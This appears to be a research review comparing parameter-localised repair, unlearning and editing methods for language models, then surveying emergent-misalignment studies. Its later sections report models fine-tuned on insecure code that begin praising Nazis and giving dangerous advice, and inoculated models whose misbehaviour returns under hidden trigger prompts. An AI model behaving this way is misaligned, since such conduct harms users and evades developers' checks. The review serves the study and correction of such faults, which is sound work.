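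The altered versions may have failed on GPT-Neo because they barely trained the model. Each raised its perplexity by less than 0.5, compared with about 2 for IRepair. Imtiaz and colleagues don't report how many steps these runs lasted. But too little training can't be the whole explanation. On GPT-2 Large without the penalty, the fixed version raised perplexity almost as much as IRepair did, and toxicity rose by 4 points. On GPT-2 XL, updating the least sensitive block raised perplexity by 3.6 and lowered toxicity by less than 1 point. These runs changed the models substantially without repairing them, so the choice of blocks seems to have mattered.

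The exception is GPT-2 XL with the penalty, where the fixed block did slightly better than the moving choice. Without the penalty, the same fixed block left a toxicity score of 37.4. IRepair's learning rate was 2.5 times as high with the penalty as without it, and the researchers list no separate rates for the altered versions. If those versions used IRepair's rates, updating one block achieved a nearly complete repair with the penalty and the higher rate, but failed without the penalty at the lower rate. The failure looks at least partly like a tuning problem, though each figure comes from a single run.

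The important missing control is updating a randomly chosen block at each step. The least sensitive block is a weak baseline because, by definition, a small step there has the least effect on toxic text, and it probably has little effect on polite text too. A random choice would often pick more influential blocks. Like the moving choice, and unlike the fixed one, it could also change many blocks over a run. If random choices also brought toxicity down to about 8, measuring sensitivity would be unnecessary.

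Imtiaz and colleagues call the higher learning rates "a crucial factor" in IRepair's success, but they also credit its focus on the most sensitive blocks, citing these tests. The tests show that some choices of block work badly, but not that choosing blocks by sensitivity works better than choosing them at random.

### An early warning from knowledge editing

Researchers who edit facts in language models faced this problem earlier, and many of them chose where to edit by causal tracing. This method garbles the subject of a sentence, restores the model's original activations at one point in the network, and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. If restoring a layer's activations brings back the answer, that layer seems to store the fact.

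Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the layers where tracing locates a fact are the best ones to edit. The tracing results gave essentially no guidance on this, and edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

Hase and colleagues' result is consistent with two explanations. Causal tracing might be bad at finding facts, or it might find them correctly but their location might not matter for editing. The result can't rule out either explanation, because nobody knew where the facts really were.

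### Planting facts in known places

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, got around this by deciding in advance where a model would store certain facts. (This is a different group from the Lee and colleagues who studied DPO and toxicity.)

The researchers first tested existing methods of choosing which parameters to update. The models had to forget a tenth of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Each method picked the 10 percent of feed-forward value vectors that seemed most involved in those facts, and unlearning then updated only these vectors. To score each method, the researchers blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions and plotted how much each blend forgot against how much it retained. A larger area under this curve means the model loses less of what it should keep for the same amount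 of forgetting.

| Choice of value vectors | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Strongest activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random choice did best in both models, including on a second measure, which compares how much the models have forgotten once they have lost 5 percent of their general usefulness. In two follow-up tests, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than random choice but did worse on the second measure. MemFlex and WAGLE both choose parameters by gradients, as IRepair does. They also compare the gradients on unwanted facts with those on facts to keep, which IRepair doesn't do with toxic and polite text, but this comparison did not make them better than random choice here.

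In the main experiment, the researchers knew the true location:

1. Fine-tune the whole model on the facts it should keep.
2. Pick 10 percent of the value vectors at random, and teach the model the facts it will later have to forget by updating only these.
3. Make the model forget those facts by updating either the same vectors or a different random 10 percent.

The experiment compared the true location with a random one using four unlearning losses, two models and five random seeds. Across both measures, this gave 16 comparisons. The true location did better in nine and the random one in seven, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. For example, with one of the losses on OLMo2, the areas were 0.639 and 0.638. Five seeds are too few to rule out a small benefit, but a large and consistent one would have shown up.

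This result is less strange than it seems, because a feed-forward part adds up its value vectors after multiplying each by its neuron's activation. Suppose that learning a fact added a vector $d$ to the value vector of neuron 1, and that a question about the fact gives neuron 1 an activation of 1 and neuron 2 an activation of 0.5. Adding $-2d$ to neuron 2's value vector then cancels the fact:

$$1 \cdot d + 0.5 \cdot (-2d) = 0$$

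The model now answers this question as if it had never learned the fact. But a differently worded question might give neuron 2 an activation of only 0.1, which would make the sum $0.8d$ and restore most of the fact. Removing $d$ from neuron 1 would have worked for both questions. An update in the wrong place can therefore work on the training questions and similar ones while leaving the fact easier to recover in other ways. Lee, Hwang and colleagues did not test relearning, so their experiment could have missed this kind of difference.

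They checked whether the unlearning losses were too indirect for updating the true region to help. They trained each feed-forward part to match its output in the model that had never learned the facts, instead of training on the model's answers. Updating the random region of Llama matched those outputs about as well as updating the true one.

Their random region, like the one it was compared with, was spread over the whole network, with about 1,400 value vectors in each of Llama's 32 layers, so it always had plenty of neurons close to the planted fact. A repair restricted to one wrong block would not have those nearby neurons to use instead. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether IRepair could do harm by choosing the wrong block. Lee, Hwang and colleagues also note that facts learned in the ordinary way, with every parameter free to change, may behave differently.

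### Mechanisms that move during training

Even a correct location might stop being correct once training begins. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked this in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They divided each model into components, such as one weight matrix of one attention head. To find the components behind a task, they replaced the signal passing between two components with one from a different input, and kept the connections where this changed the output most.

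They then trained the model in three ways, updating the whole model, 800 located components (about a fifth of the total), or 800 random components with the same balance of attention and feed-forward matrices. The table shows the results for unlearning either hazardous biology knowledge or induction in Mistral-7B. Induction is the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". Forgetting is 1 minus accuracy on the unlearned task, and retention is accuracy on unrelated science questions.

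| Task and measure | All parameters | Random components | Located components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: forgetting | 0.685 | 0.716 | 0.736 |
| Biology: retention | 0.467 | 0.441 | 0.457 |
| Induction: forgetting | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.955 |
| Induction: retention | 0.324 | 0.359 | 0.367 |

For induction, training randomly chosen components gave nearly all the benefit of training the located ones. This suggests that the benefit came mostly from making a smaller change or from easier tuning, rather than from choosing the right components. The study can't distinguish between these two explanations, because it appears to have used the same learning rate for all three kinds of training.

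Location helped slightly more with the biology questions, though updating all parameters retained the most. The questions have four options, so a model that had forgotten everything and guessed would score 0.75 on forgetting, which leaves little room above 0.736. Differences this small are also hard to trust. Chen, Chen and colleagues say results varied little across five seeds, but they give no error estimates for these figures. When they trained on induction alone, the located version's score went from 0.54 to 0.39 to 0.67 in three consecutive passes through the data.

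Their explanation is that a task's mechanism moves as the model trains. They measured the movement by adding up how much each connection's effect had changed. When all parameters could change, attention components moved much more than feed-forward ones, by 1.65 against 0.84 for induction and 1.15 against 0.46 for a set of factual questions. The mechanism moved somewhat even when the model had answered every training example correctly from the start. A developer who finds the important components before training and freezes the rest may therefore freeze some that the model would have come to rely on.

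On this account, location is a better guide for facts because facts depend more on feed-forward matrices, which change less. Editing and unlearning studies mostly use facts, so Chen, Chen and colleagues describe the apparent success of localisation there as an "illusion of effectiveness".

To test the explanation, they trained the whole model on arithmetic, located the important components in the trained model, and then went back to the original model and trained only those. This worked substantially better than training the components they had located before training, both for arithmetic and for the task they wanted to preserve. The result supports their account, but they tested it only on arithmetic. The method is also impractical because it requires a complete full-parameter run first. It selects the components that training uses, which may differ from those that produced the original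 behaviour.

A second check is less convincing. The researchers varied the number of components and argue that located ones overtake random ones at 3,000 to 3,500, which is nearly 80 percent of the model's components. But at every size, arithmetic accuracy was 0.71 to 0.76 with located components and 0.72 to 0.75 with random ones. Accuracy on the preserved task was 0.24 to 0.27, about what guessing would give on its four-option questions, so it could hardly have revealed side effects.

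IRepair avoids the problem of an outdated location by reselecting the block to update at each step. The poor results of its fixed version fit this account. But choosing a random block at each step would also avoid the problem, because no block would be permanently frozen.

### Which places resist relearning

Relearning, which also separated REPO from DPO, is a stricter test of whether it matters which parameters are updated than asking the same questions again. Retraining on half of a set of unlearned facts shouldn't bring back the other half if unlearning changed the source of the facts, but it may if unlearning only blocked the route from the facts to the answer.

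Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, used this test on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find where a model retrieves the sport, they trained a probe on the activations after each layer and noted where its accuracy rose fastest, which was early, between the second layer and the seventh or eighth. They then updated only the feed-forward parts of those layers. Causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster approximation of it, tended to pick out later components that turn the fact into an answer.

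In one test, the models had to forget every basketball player's sport. The figures are percentages.

| Parameters updated | Correct on basketball players, original wording | Correct on basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
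| All feed-forward parts | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| All parameters | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

After unlearning with attribution patching, the models never gave the right answer to the question in its original wording, but they still gave it 77 percent of the time when the question was multiple-choice. One would expect this from the cancelling neurons in the example above. Updating the fact-lookup layers worked for both wordings.

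Location clearly mattered here, but mainly because some locations gave poor results. Updating all the parameters came fairly close to the best location and did far better than either kind of tracing. A developer who isn't confident of having found the right location might therefore do better to update all the parameters. The random components did worst in the original wording, but Guo and colleagues reused the learning rate they had chosen for causal tracing instead of tuning it separately.

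For the relearning test, the researchers edited models to give the wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained them on the correct sports for half of those athletes. The models recovered the correct sports for up to 63 percent of the other half when causal tracing had determined where to edit, compared with about 20 percent when the edits were made in the fact-lookup layers. This is the study's best-known result, but in an appendix the researchers describe the random and full-parameter versions as "competitive" with the fact-lookup layers on the same test. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that causal tracing picks a poor place to edit than that the fact-lookup layers are a uniquely good one.

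Relearning also did not distinguish between the methods in the study's other tasks. With a more varied set of facts, no version recovered more than 7 percent. When the models had learned to give golf as the sport of every basketball player, retraining on half the players restored the right answer for all of them, whichever parameters the researchers had updated. The forgotten facts all had the same answer, so the models could generalise from the retrained half even if no knowledge of the other half had survived.

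### How much depends on the learning rate

Some of the clearest evidence on tuning also comes from Guo and colleagues, who tried six learning rates for changing 16 facts in Gemma-7B. The table shows the percentage of other facts that the model still got right.

| Learning rate | Fact-lookup layers | Causal tracing | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 86.9 | 84.9 | 98.2 |
| 0.000005 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
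| 0.00001 | 97.5 | 98.4 | 89.2 |
| 0.00002 | 95.0 | 96.1 | 80.7 |
| 0.00005 | 82.2 | 84.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.0001 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 9.4 |

At a learning rate of 0.000005, all three versions learned the new facts almost perfectly and kept at least 98 percent of the other facts. At 0.00005, the rate that Imtiaz and colleagues chose for IRepair + KL, the version that updated all the parameters lost nearly all of the other facts, while the localised versions kept more than four fifths. There was almost no difference on this measure when each version was trained at its best rate, so a comparison at 0.00005 alone would greatly overstate the advantage of localisation.

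The two localised versions tolerated high learning rates equally well, although they updated different parts of the model and their edits carried over to multiple-choice questions to very different degrees. This tolerance therefore seems to come from updating a smaller part of the model, and it is little evidence that the right part was chosen.

Easier tuning explains less of IRepair's results, because Imtiaz and colleagues tuned each method's learning rate separately. But a developer with a small tuning set may find a good setting for one block more reliably than for a whole model.

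### LACUNA: relearning when the location is known

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) combined planted facts with a test of whether the facts return. They took 1,200 fictional people from an existing collection, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and divided them into six groups. They then continued training models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of these details and ordinary text. Training on the ordinary text could change every weight, but training on a group's details could change only the random 5 percent of weights assigned to that group. Three groups supplied the details to forget, and the other three the details to keep.

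The researchers could then check whether unlearning changed the right weights. Their precision score is roughly the probability that a weight from the planted region changed more than a weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. They also built OracleGrad, a method with the unfair advantage of updating only the weights where the details to forget were planted. Its simple loss raises the model's error on those details and lowers it on the details to keep. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The last two columns give the percentage of tokens the model still predicted correctly.

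| Method | Precision | Details to forget | Details to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 |

AlphaEdit and MemFlex are designed to localise their updates, but their precision was no better than chance. SimNPO, which can update every weight, caused far more forgetting, with precision only slightly above chance. It also lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 28.8 points, compared with 1.5 for OracleGrad.

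To see whether the details would return, Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models to answer questions about a separate set of people, then asked them up to 200 times for each forgotten detail. Models unlearned with OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, while those unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many. But for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO models resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad models. This suggests that a model can resist this attack without precise unlearning, at least for some kinds of information.

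LACUNA shows that unlearning can work very well when the method is given the true location of the facts. It doesn't show that the location was the reason, because the researchers report no run that applies the same loss to a wrong region of the same size or to the whole model, and OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in loss as well as in which weights they update. Lee, Hwang and colleagues did include a wrong region and found no benefit from the right one, but they didn't try to bring the facts back. The two studies are compatible, because the true location may make little difference to what a model answers just after unlearning but a larger difference to how easily the facts return.

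### From facts and skills to toxicity

These findings only partly apply to toxicity. An email address is an arbitrary string that a model has either memorised or not, whereas toxicity is a tendency that appears in many contexts and relies on ordinary vocabulary and grammar. The experimenters also restricted the planted facts to particular weights. Pretraining doesn't restrict where a model learns toxic behaviour, so toxicity may have no single true location.

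Unlearning also differs from repair in its goal, which is to remove information from the model. A repair can succeed even if the model still recognises insults. Changing parameters elsewhere in the network to cancel the behaviour could be an acceptable repair, as long as it works across prompts and the developer controls the weights.

It is also unclear whether toxicity counts as knowledge or skill in Chen, Chen and colleagues' division. Some feed-forward neurons promote swear words, which looks like stored knowledge. Deciding when an insult fits the context probably depends on attention as well, which looks more like a skill. If their account is right, a location found before training would be a better guide to the knowledge than to the skill.

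Relearning is harder to interpret for toxicity. Toxic examples are more like the basketball players than a list of unrelated facts, in that a few of them can teach a model to be toxic in general, whether or not the original mechanism survived. If a repaired model relearns toxicity quickly, it may still contain the original mechanism, or toxicity may just be easy to learn.

Two studies of harmful or toxic text compared chosen locations with random ones, and both suggest that location matters. DINM made more responses safe when it edited its chosen layer than when it edited a random one, although the text was also less fluent. In CausalDetox, steering chosen attention heads lowered toxicity much more than steering random ones, but this comparison didn't involve changing any weights.

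Together with IRepair's own tests, this makes it likely that updating some parts of a model repairs toxicity much less well than updating others. It is much less clear that a developer needs to find the best part to update, or that IRepair's gradient norm can be used to find it.

### The experiment that would settle it

To find out why IRepair works, researchers could repair the same models with the same examples and loss, and change only how they choose the parameters. Besides IRepair and full-parameter fine-tuning, they would need three controls. The first would update a new random block at each step, and the second would update the same randomly chosen block throughout. The third would update the blocks that IRepair chose in a shuffled order, so each block would get as many updates as in IRepair, but the choice at each step would no longer depend on the current toxic examples.

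| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| IRepair beats its own choices in shuffled order | Matching the block to the current examples helps |
| The shuffled choices beat a random block at each step | Some blocks are better places to repair in general |
| A random block at each step beats one random fixed block | Spreading the repair over many blocks helps |
| A random block at each step beats updating all parameters | Changing less at once helps |

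Researchers would need to train each version at several learning rates and compare toxicity at equal perplexity. If the random block matched IRepair, and full-parameter fine-tuning matched both at its own best learning rate, easier tuning would be the most likely explanation for IRepair's advantage.

The experiment would also need repeated runs. If toxicity varies between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, which is typical of Li and Wang's results, ten runs of each version give a standard error of about 3.6 points for the difference between two averages. That is easily small enough to detect a gap like the 33 points between IRepair and the version that updated the least sensitive block, but too large to detect a gap of 5 points. Testing five versions at four learning rates, with ten runs each, would require 200 repairs. Without the KL penalty, IRepair took about 25 minutes on average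 in Imtiaz and colleagues' tests, so at that speed the whole experiment would take about 85 hours on one A100 for each model.

A relearning test should follow, using one kind of toxicity for retraining and another for testing. For example, researchers could retrain each repaired model on insults about intelligence and check whether threats return. They should give the same retraining to a model that was never toxic, to see how much of the effect is new learning.

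A second experiment could plant the toxicity, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues planted facts. Researchers would take a model trained on filtered text and teach it to insult people by updating only a chosen set of blocks. They would then repair it by updating those blocks, an equal number of other blocks, or the whole model, and compare toxicity, perplexity and relearning. This would show whether targeting the blocks where the toxicity was planted improves repair. If it doesn't, better methods for finding toxic blocks are unlikely to help. If it does, the benefit may still be smaller for ordinary toxicity, which models learn without updates being restricted to a few blocks.

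## How far a correction spreads beyond its training examples

A good repair carries over to new prompts where the fault appears and leaves unrelated answers alone. For example, a developer might train an insulting chatbot on 500 polite answers to questions about politicians. The developer also wants it to stop insulting footballers and neighbours, since no training set covers everyone it might insult. But the same training could also make it refuse to summarise a harsh book review. Choosing which parameters to update doesn't directly control either effect.

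The toxicity comparisons use Wikipedia prompts for training and web prompts for testing, so a lower toxicity score is some evidence that the correction spreads as intended. Their only measure of unwanted spread is perplexity, which would barely change if the model also started refusing requests for book reviews.

Studies of emergent misalignment examine much more closely how far a change in behaviour spreads. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security holes and the model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Most of these studies train bad behaviour into a well-behaved model, so they give only indirect evidence about repair, because a correction may not spread in the same way as a fault.

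### Few trained numbers can change many answers

A rank-1 LoRA correction to a weight matrix $W_0$ consists of two vectors, $a$ and $b$. Its effect on an input $x$ is

$$(W_0 + b a^\top)x = W_0 x + (a \cdot x)\, b$$

A rank-one update $ba^\top$ to an attention matrix in GPT-2 medium trains only 2,048 numbers, but it pushes the output along $b$ for every input $x$ that isn't perpendicular to $a$. If $a \cdot x$ is 2 on the training prompts and 1 on questions about cooking, the cooking questions get half the push. A full-parameter update to the same matrix can combine up to 1,024 such terms, so it could cancel the push on other inputs, although an ordinary loss doesn't reward this.

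*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment. The paper also gives a useful definition of this unwanted spread: misalignment is emergent if both the prompt and the harmful content lie outside the training domain, and the model has not simply become incoherent. A model that was trained to give bad medical advice and now gives more of it has only learned what it was taught.

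Most studies measure this by asking a model a short list of questions, having a second language model judge the answers, and reporting the share that are coherent but misaligned. Domingues and colleagues point out that this rate depends on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. When they measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, they also found that models with nearly the same overall rate had quite different profiles. The percentages below are therefore best compared within a study.

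### LoRA spread a fault that full fine-tuning mostly contained

Drake and Eberstadt compared full-parameter fine-tuning with rank-32 LoRA on every linear layer of Qwen2.5-32B, using 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, none about code, and collected 800 answers per training run. They repeated the experiment with bad medical advice, which is openly harmful, and with good medical advice as a control. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

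| Training data | LoRA | Full-parameter fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (four runs) | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Bad medical advice (one run) | 25.1 | 22.1 |
| Good medical advice (one run) | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With insecure code, LoRA spread the misalignment further than full fine-tuning did, even though it trained far fewer parameters. LoRA produced clearly more misalignment with insecure code than with secure code in three of the four runs, and in a fifth run that is not included in the averages. In the remaining run, it produced no more. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning doesn't seem to come from the training software or the learning rate, because LoRA still produced 3.5 percent misalignment when Drake and Eberstadt used the same script and rate for both.

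But full fine-tuning also changed the model's answers to unrelated questions. In one run, the model answered 702 of the 800 questions with code, although none of them asked for any. The misalignment rate doesn't count this very broad change in behaviour, which also left only 87 coherent prose answers in which misalignment could show up. At half the learning rate, the model wrote 429 coherent prose answers, of which 1.6 percent were misaligned, compared with 6.1 percent for LoRA at the same learning rate. So full fine-tuning still spread less misalignment than LoRA, but the gap was smaller than the main result suggests.

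Within LoRA, the smallest adapter spread the fault most. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the misalignment rate was 10.4 percent at rank 1, 7.4 at rank 8, 5.1 at rank 32 and 1.3 at rank 64. Other learning rates complicate this:

| Learning rate | Rank 1 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.00001 | 10.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.00003 | 3.8 | 0.6 |

At the lowest rate, the rank-1 adapter had not learned to write insecure code, so there was no learned behaviour to spread. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that rank and the amount of training together determine how far the behaviour spreads. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment from insecure code stayed at or below about 2 percent at every rank, so the pattern also depends on model size.

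### Why a model may learn the broad lesson

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that general harmfulness is a more efficient and stable solution to the training task than harmfulness in one domain. They had to add a KL penalty to obtain the narrow solution.

A model with two weights shows how training on one topic can change answers on others. The weight $g$ makes all answers more harmful. The weight $m$ affects only medical answers, and it is half as effective because it must also detect the topic. The push towards harmful answers is $g + 0.5m$ on medical questions and $g$ on all others. Both weights start at zero, and the training data require a push of 2 on medical questions.

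| Training | $g$ | $m$ | Distance moved | Push on medical questions | Push on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Heavy penalty on other questions | 0 | 4 | 4.0 | 2 | 0 |

Gradient descent moves $g$ twice as fast as $m$, so most of the harmfulness spreads to other topics, even though the training data contain only medical questions. The penalty confines the fault to medical questions, but the weights have to move more than twice as far.

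The penalty's effect depends on which text it is applied to. In this example, it applies to the other questions but not the medical ones. Kaczér and colleagues applied their penalty to the training text itself, and it held back much of the narrow behaviour as well as the broad.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for an easier way to reach a narrow solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the rate to help training move from one solution to another. No run had substantially better general behaviour at an equal or lower training loss. They used only LoRA, so they did not test whether full fine-tuning would find a narrower solution.

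If corrections work the same way, a model trained on polite answers about politicians would mostly learn to be polite in general, because that is the easiest change that fits the examples. This would be welcome when repairing toxicity, but a penalty could then make the repair too narrow. If the reference text included the model's usual answers about footballers, including mild insults, the penalty would preserve those answers while the ones about politicians improved.

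### Capacity and distance

Drake and Eberstadt add that breadth depends on the training method as well as the data. They explain their results with two quantities, capacity and distance. Capacity is the freedom a method has to build a mechanism just for the training task. Distance is how far that task is from general misalignment in the model's internal representations.

Insecure code is distant from general misalignment because nothing in the examples openly signals harm. Full fine-tuning has the capacity to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code. Low-rank LoRA has less capacity, so it strengthens an existing direction in the model that represents a generally malicious character. This makes insecure code somewhat more likely, but it also affects many other answers. Bad medical advice is much closer to general misalignment, so training on it makes the model generally misaligned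 with either method.

Some of their tests support this account. Before fine-tuning, moving the model's internal vectors along the misalignment direction made insecure code easier to predict, with a slope of −0.52 in the loss, compared with −0.37 for secure code and about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope was only −0.004, as expected if the model no longer needed the shortcut. They also ruled out the size of the weight change as the explanation. Full fine-tuning still spread little misalignment when they penalised the change heavily enough to stop the model from learning insecure code.

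Open harmfulness is also different from closeness. Extreme sports advice was the most openly harmful of the four datasets tested, but full fine-tuning on it gave only 6.4 percent misaligned answers, compared with 13.9 percent for financial advice and 21.7 percent for medical advice.

The account's claim about distance is still weakly supported, because the direct measure of distance barely separated medical advice from code. The slope of the loss after training did put all four datasets in the right order, but a random ordering would be right one time in 24. Because the slope was measured after training, it may also be a result of the spread rather than its cause.

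All of this evidence comes from one model family. Drake and Eberstadt also tried Gemma-2-27B, which learned to write insecure code, but only 1.7 percent of its other answers were misaligned, against 0.5 percent for the control, and that difference could be chance. GPT-4o becomes broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, but OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether that fine-tuning updated every parameter. The evidence from this one family is a good reason not to assume that LoRA is narrow, but it can't reliably predict which method will be narrower in another model. It is also of little use for predicting how IRepair will behave, because IRepair makes unrestricted changes to one block at a time and so differs from both methods.

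### Steering away from misalignment during training

Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice while pushing it away from a direction thought to carry the unwanted behaviour. They subtracted a multiple of this misalignment direction from the internal vectors in three layers throughout training, then stopped subtracting it before the test. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over three runs.

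| Model | No steering | Steered away from misalignment | Steered along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 49.7 | between 15.5 and 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2 | 28.4 | 12.0 |

Misalignment rose in all six runs. A likely reason is that the model learns to compensate for the steering. Suppose the bad advice requires a value of 3 along the misalignment direction, and steering subtracts 2. The model must then learn a value of 5 to fit the examples, and that value remains when the steering stops. Adding the direction during training has the opposite effect, as in the persona-vector defence that Kaczér and colleagues tested.

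Unlike a model in training, a finished model cannot compensate for steering. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment by steering single features during text generation.

Drake and Eberstadt think the type of data explains why removing a direction sometimes helps and sometimes backfires. With insecure code, keeping training perpendicular to the misalignment direction (a form of concept-ablation fine-tuning) reduced misalignment from 4.8 to 1.6 percent. But that test also used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and it removed the whole component along the direction instead of subtracting a fixed amount. A model can overcome a fixed subtraction by learning a larger value, but it can't overcome complete removal in that way. Applying complete removal to the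 medical data would show whether the data or the operation made the difference.

Steering during a repair could fail for a related reason. If a developer subtracted a toxicity direction while training on polite text, the steering would make that text more likely and leave the training less to correct. Some of the toxicity might return when the steering stopped. Nobody seems to have tested this on toxicity.

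### Inoculation and hidden conditions

Inoculation prompting gives the bad training examples an innocent explanation. Drake and Eberstadt added a note to each training prompt saying that the user had asked for the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. With LoRA on Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned answers fell from about 5 percent to none out of 800 in each of three runs. The insecure share of the model's ordinary code also fell, from 28 to 10 percent, so inoculation suppressed the narrow behaviour as well as the broad. Presumably the model had learned to write insecure code on request, which would not lead to malicious behaviour elsewhere.

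Inoculation can leave misbehaviour that appears only under certain conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 after training it on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes, a method close to Drake and Eberstadt's version of inoculation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the same questions came with a note about preparing material for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3 percent.

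Another of their tests used 90 innocuous answers that together match Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when the question had the same format as the training examples. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly prevented this, but repeating the instruction at test time raised the rate to nearly 100 percent. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the behaviour back in a substantial share of answers.

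Similarity in wording to the training prompts is only a rough guide to whether a prompt will trigger a suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the best predictor in Qwen2.5 models was how similar the model's internal representation of a prompt was to its representations of the training prompts.

Inoculation is a way to train on bad examples safely, so it has no direct use in a repair that trains on good ones. But a correction could also come to depend on unnoticed features of its training data. For instance, a model repaired on Wikipedia prompts might learn to be polite mainly in similar text. The results on web prompts suggest that this isn't a serious problem for toxicity, though they don't cover dialogue.

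### Correcting a misaligned model

A few studies repair the models they have misaligned, and so provide more direct evidence. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) misaligned GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on a small number of good examples, either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1 percent of the model's answers to 44 test questions were misaligned when it had been retrained on secure code, and 0.5 percent when it had been retrained on health advice. The 0.1 percent was a single ambiguous answer. The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, while 35 steps of four would be 140. On any of these counts, a correction of at most 200 examples spread very widely.

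Retraining reduced every kind of misbehaviour on a wider set of tests, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from another domain mainly suppress the spread of the fault, while examples from the same domain do more to reverse the fault itself. If so, developers can't rely on examples of general good behaviour to remove a specific fault.

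In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to test more systematically how far misalignment and corrections spread. They misaligned a separate model on each of the 12 combinations of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more easily to other subjects than to other tasks. For instance, a model trained on bad tutoring was more misaligned as a tutor in any subject than a model trained on bad critiques. Corrections spread more evenly, and good examples from most of the 12 combinations brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of 240 prompts, whichever task had caused it.

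How fast a correction spreads is less certain. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and to resist the second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again. Part of the apparent correction had evidently come from a change in style. Repair studies that use paired examples should check for differences in length, since a preference for shorter or longer text could also lower a toxicity score.

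A correction can also leave a small fault that appears only with certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers. With the full 10,000, misalignment was near zero on ordinary questions but 0.41 percent when a system prompt asked for the answer in a code template, mostly on two of the eight questions. Mixing the good and bad examples in one training set left much more misalignment. With 20 percent insecure code in the mixture, the model looked safe on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time with the code template.

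In all these experiments, the researchers had installed the fault with a brief fine-tune shortly before correcting it. Toxicity comes from pretraining on a vast amount of text and may be harder to remove. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) comes closer to an ordinary repair because it starts with a model that developers had trained to be helpful but not safe. Training it on examples of safe behaviour significantly reduced harmful answers, even in categories of harm left out of the examples.
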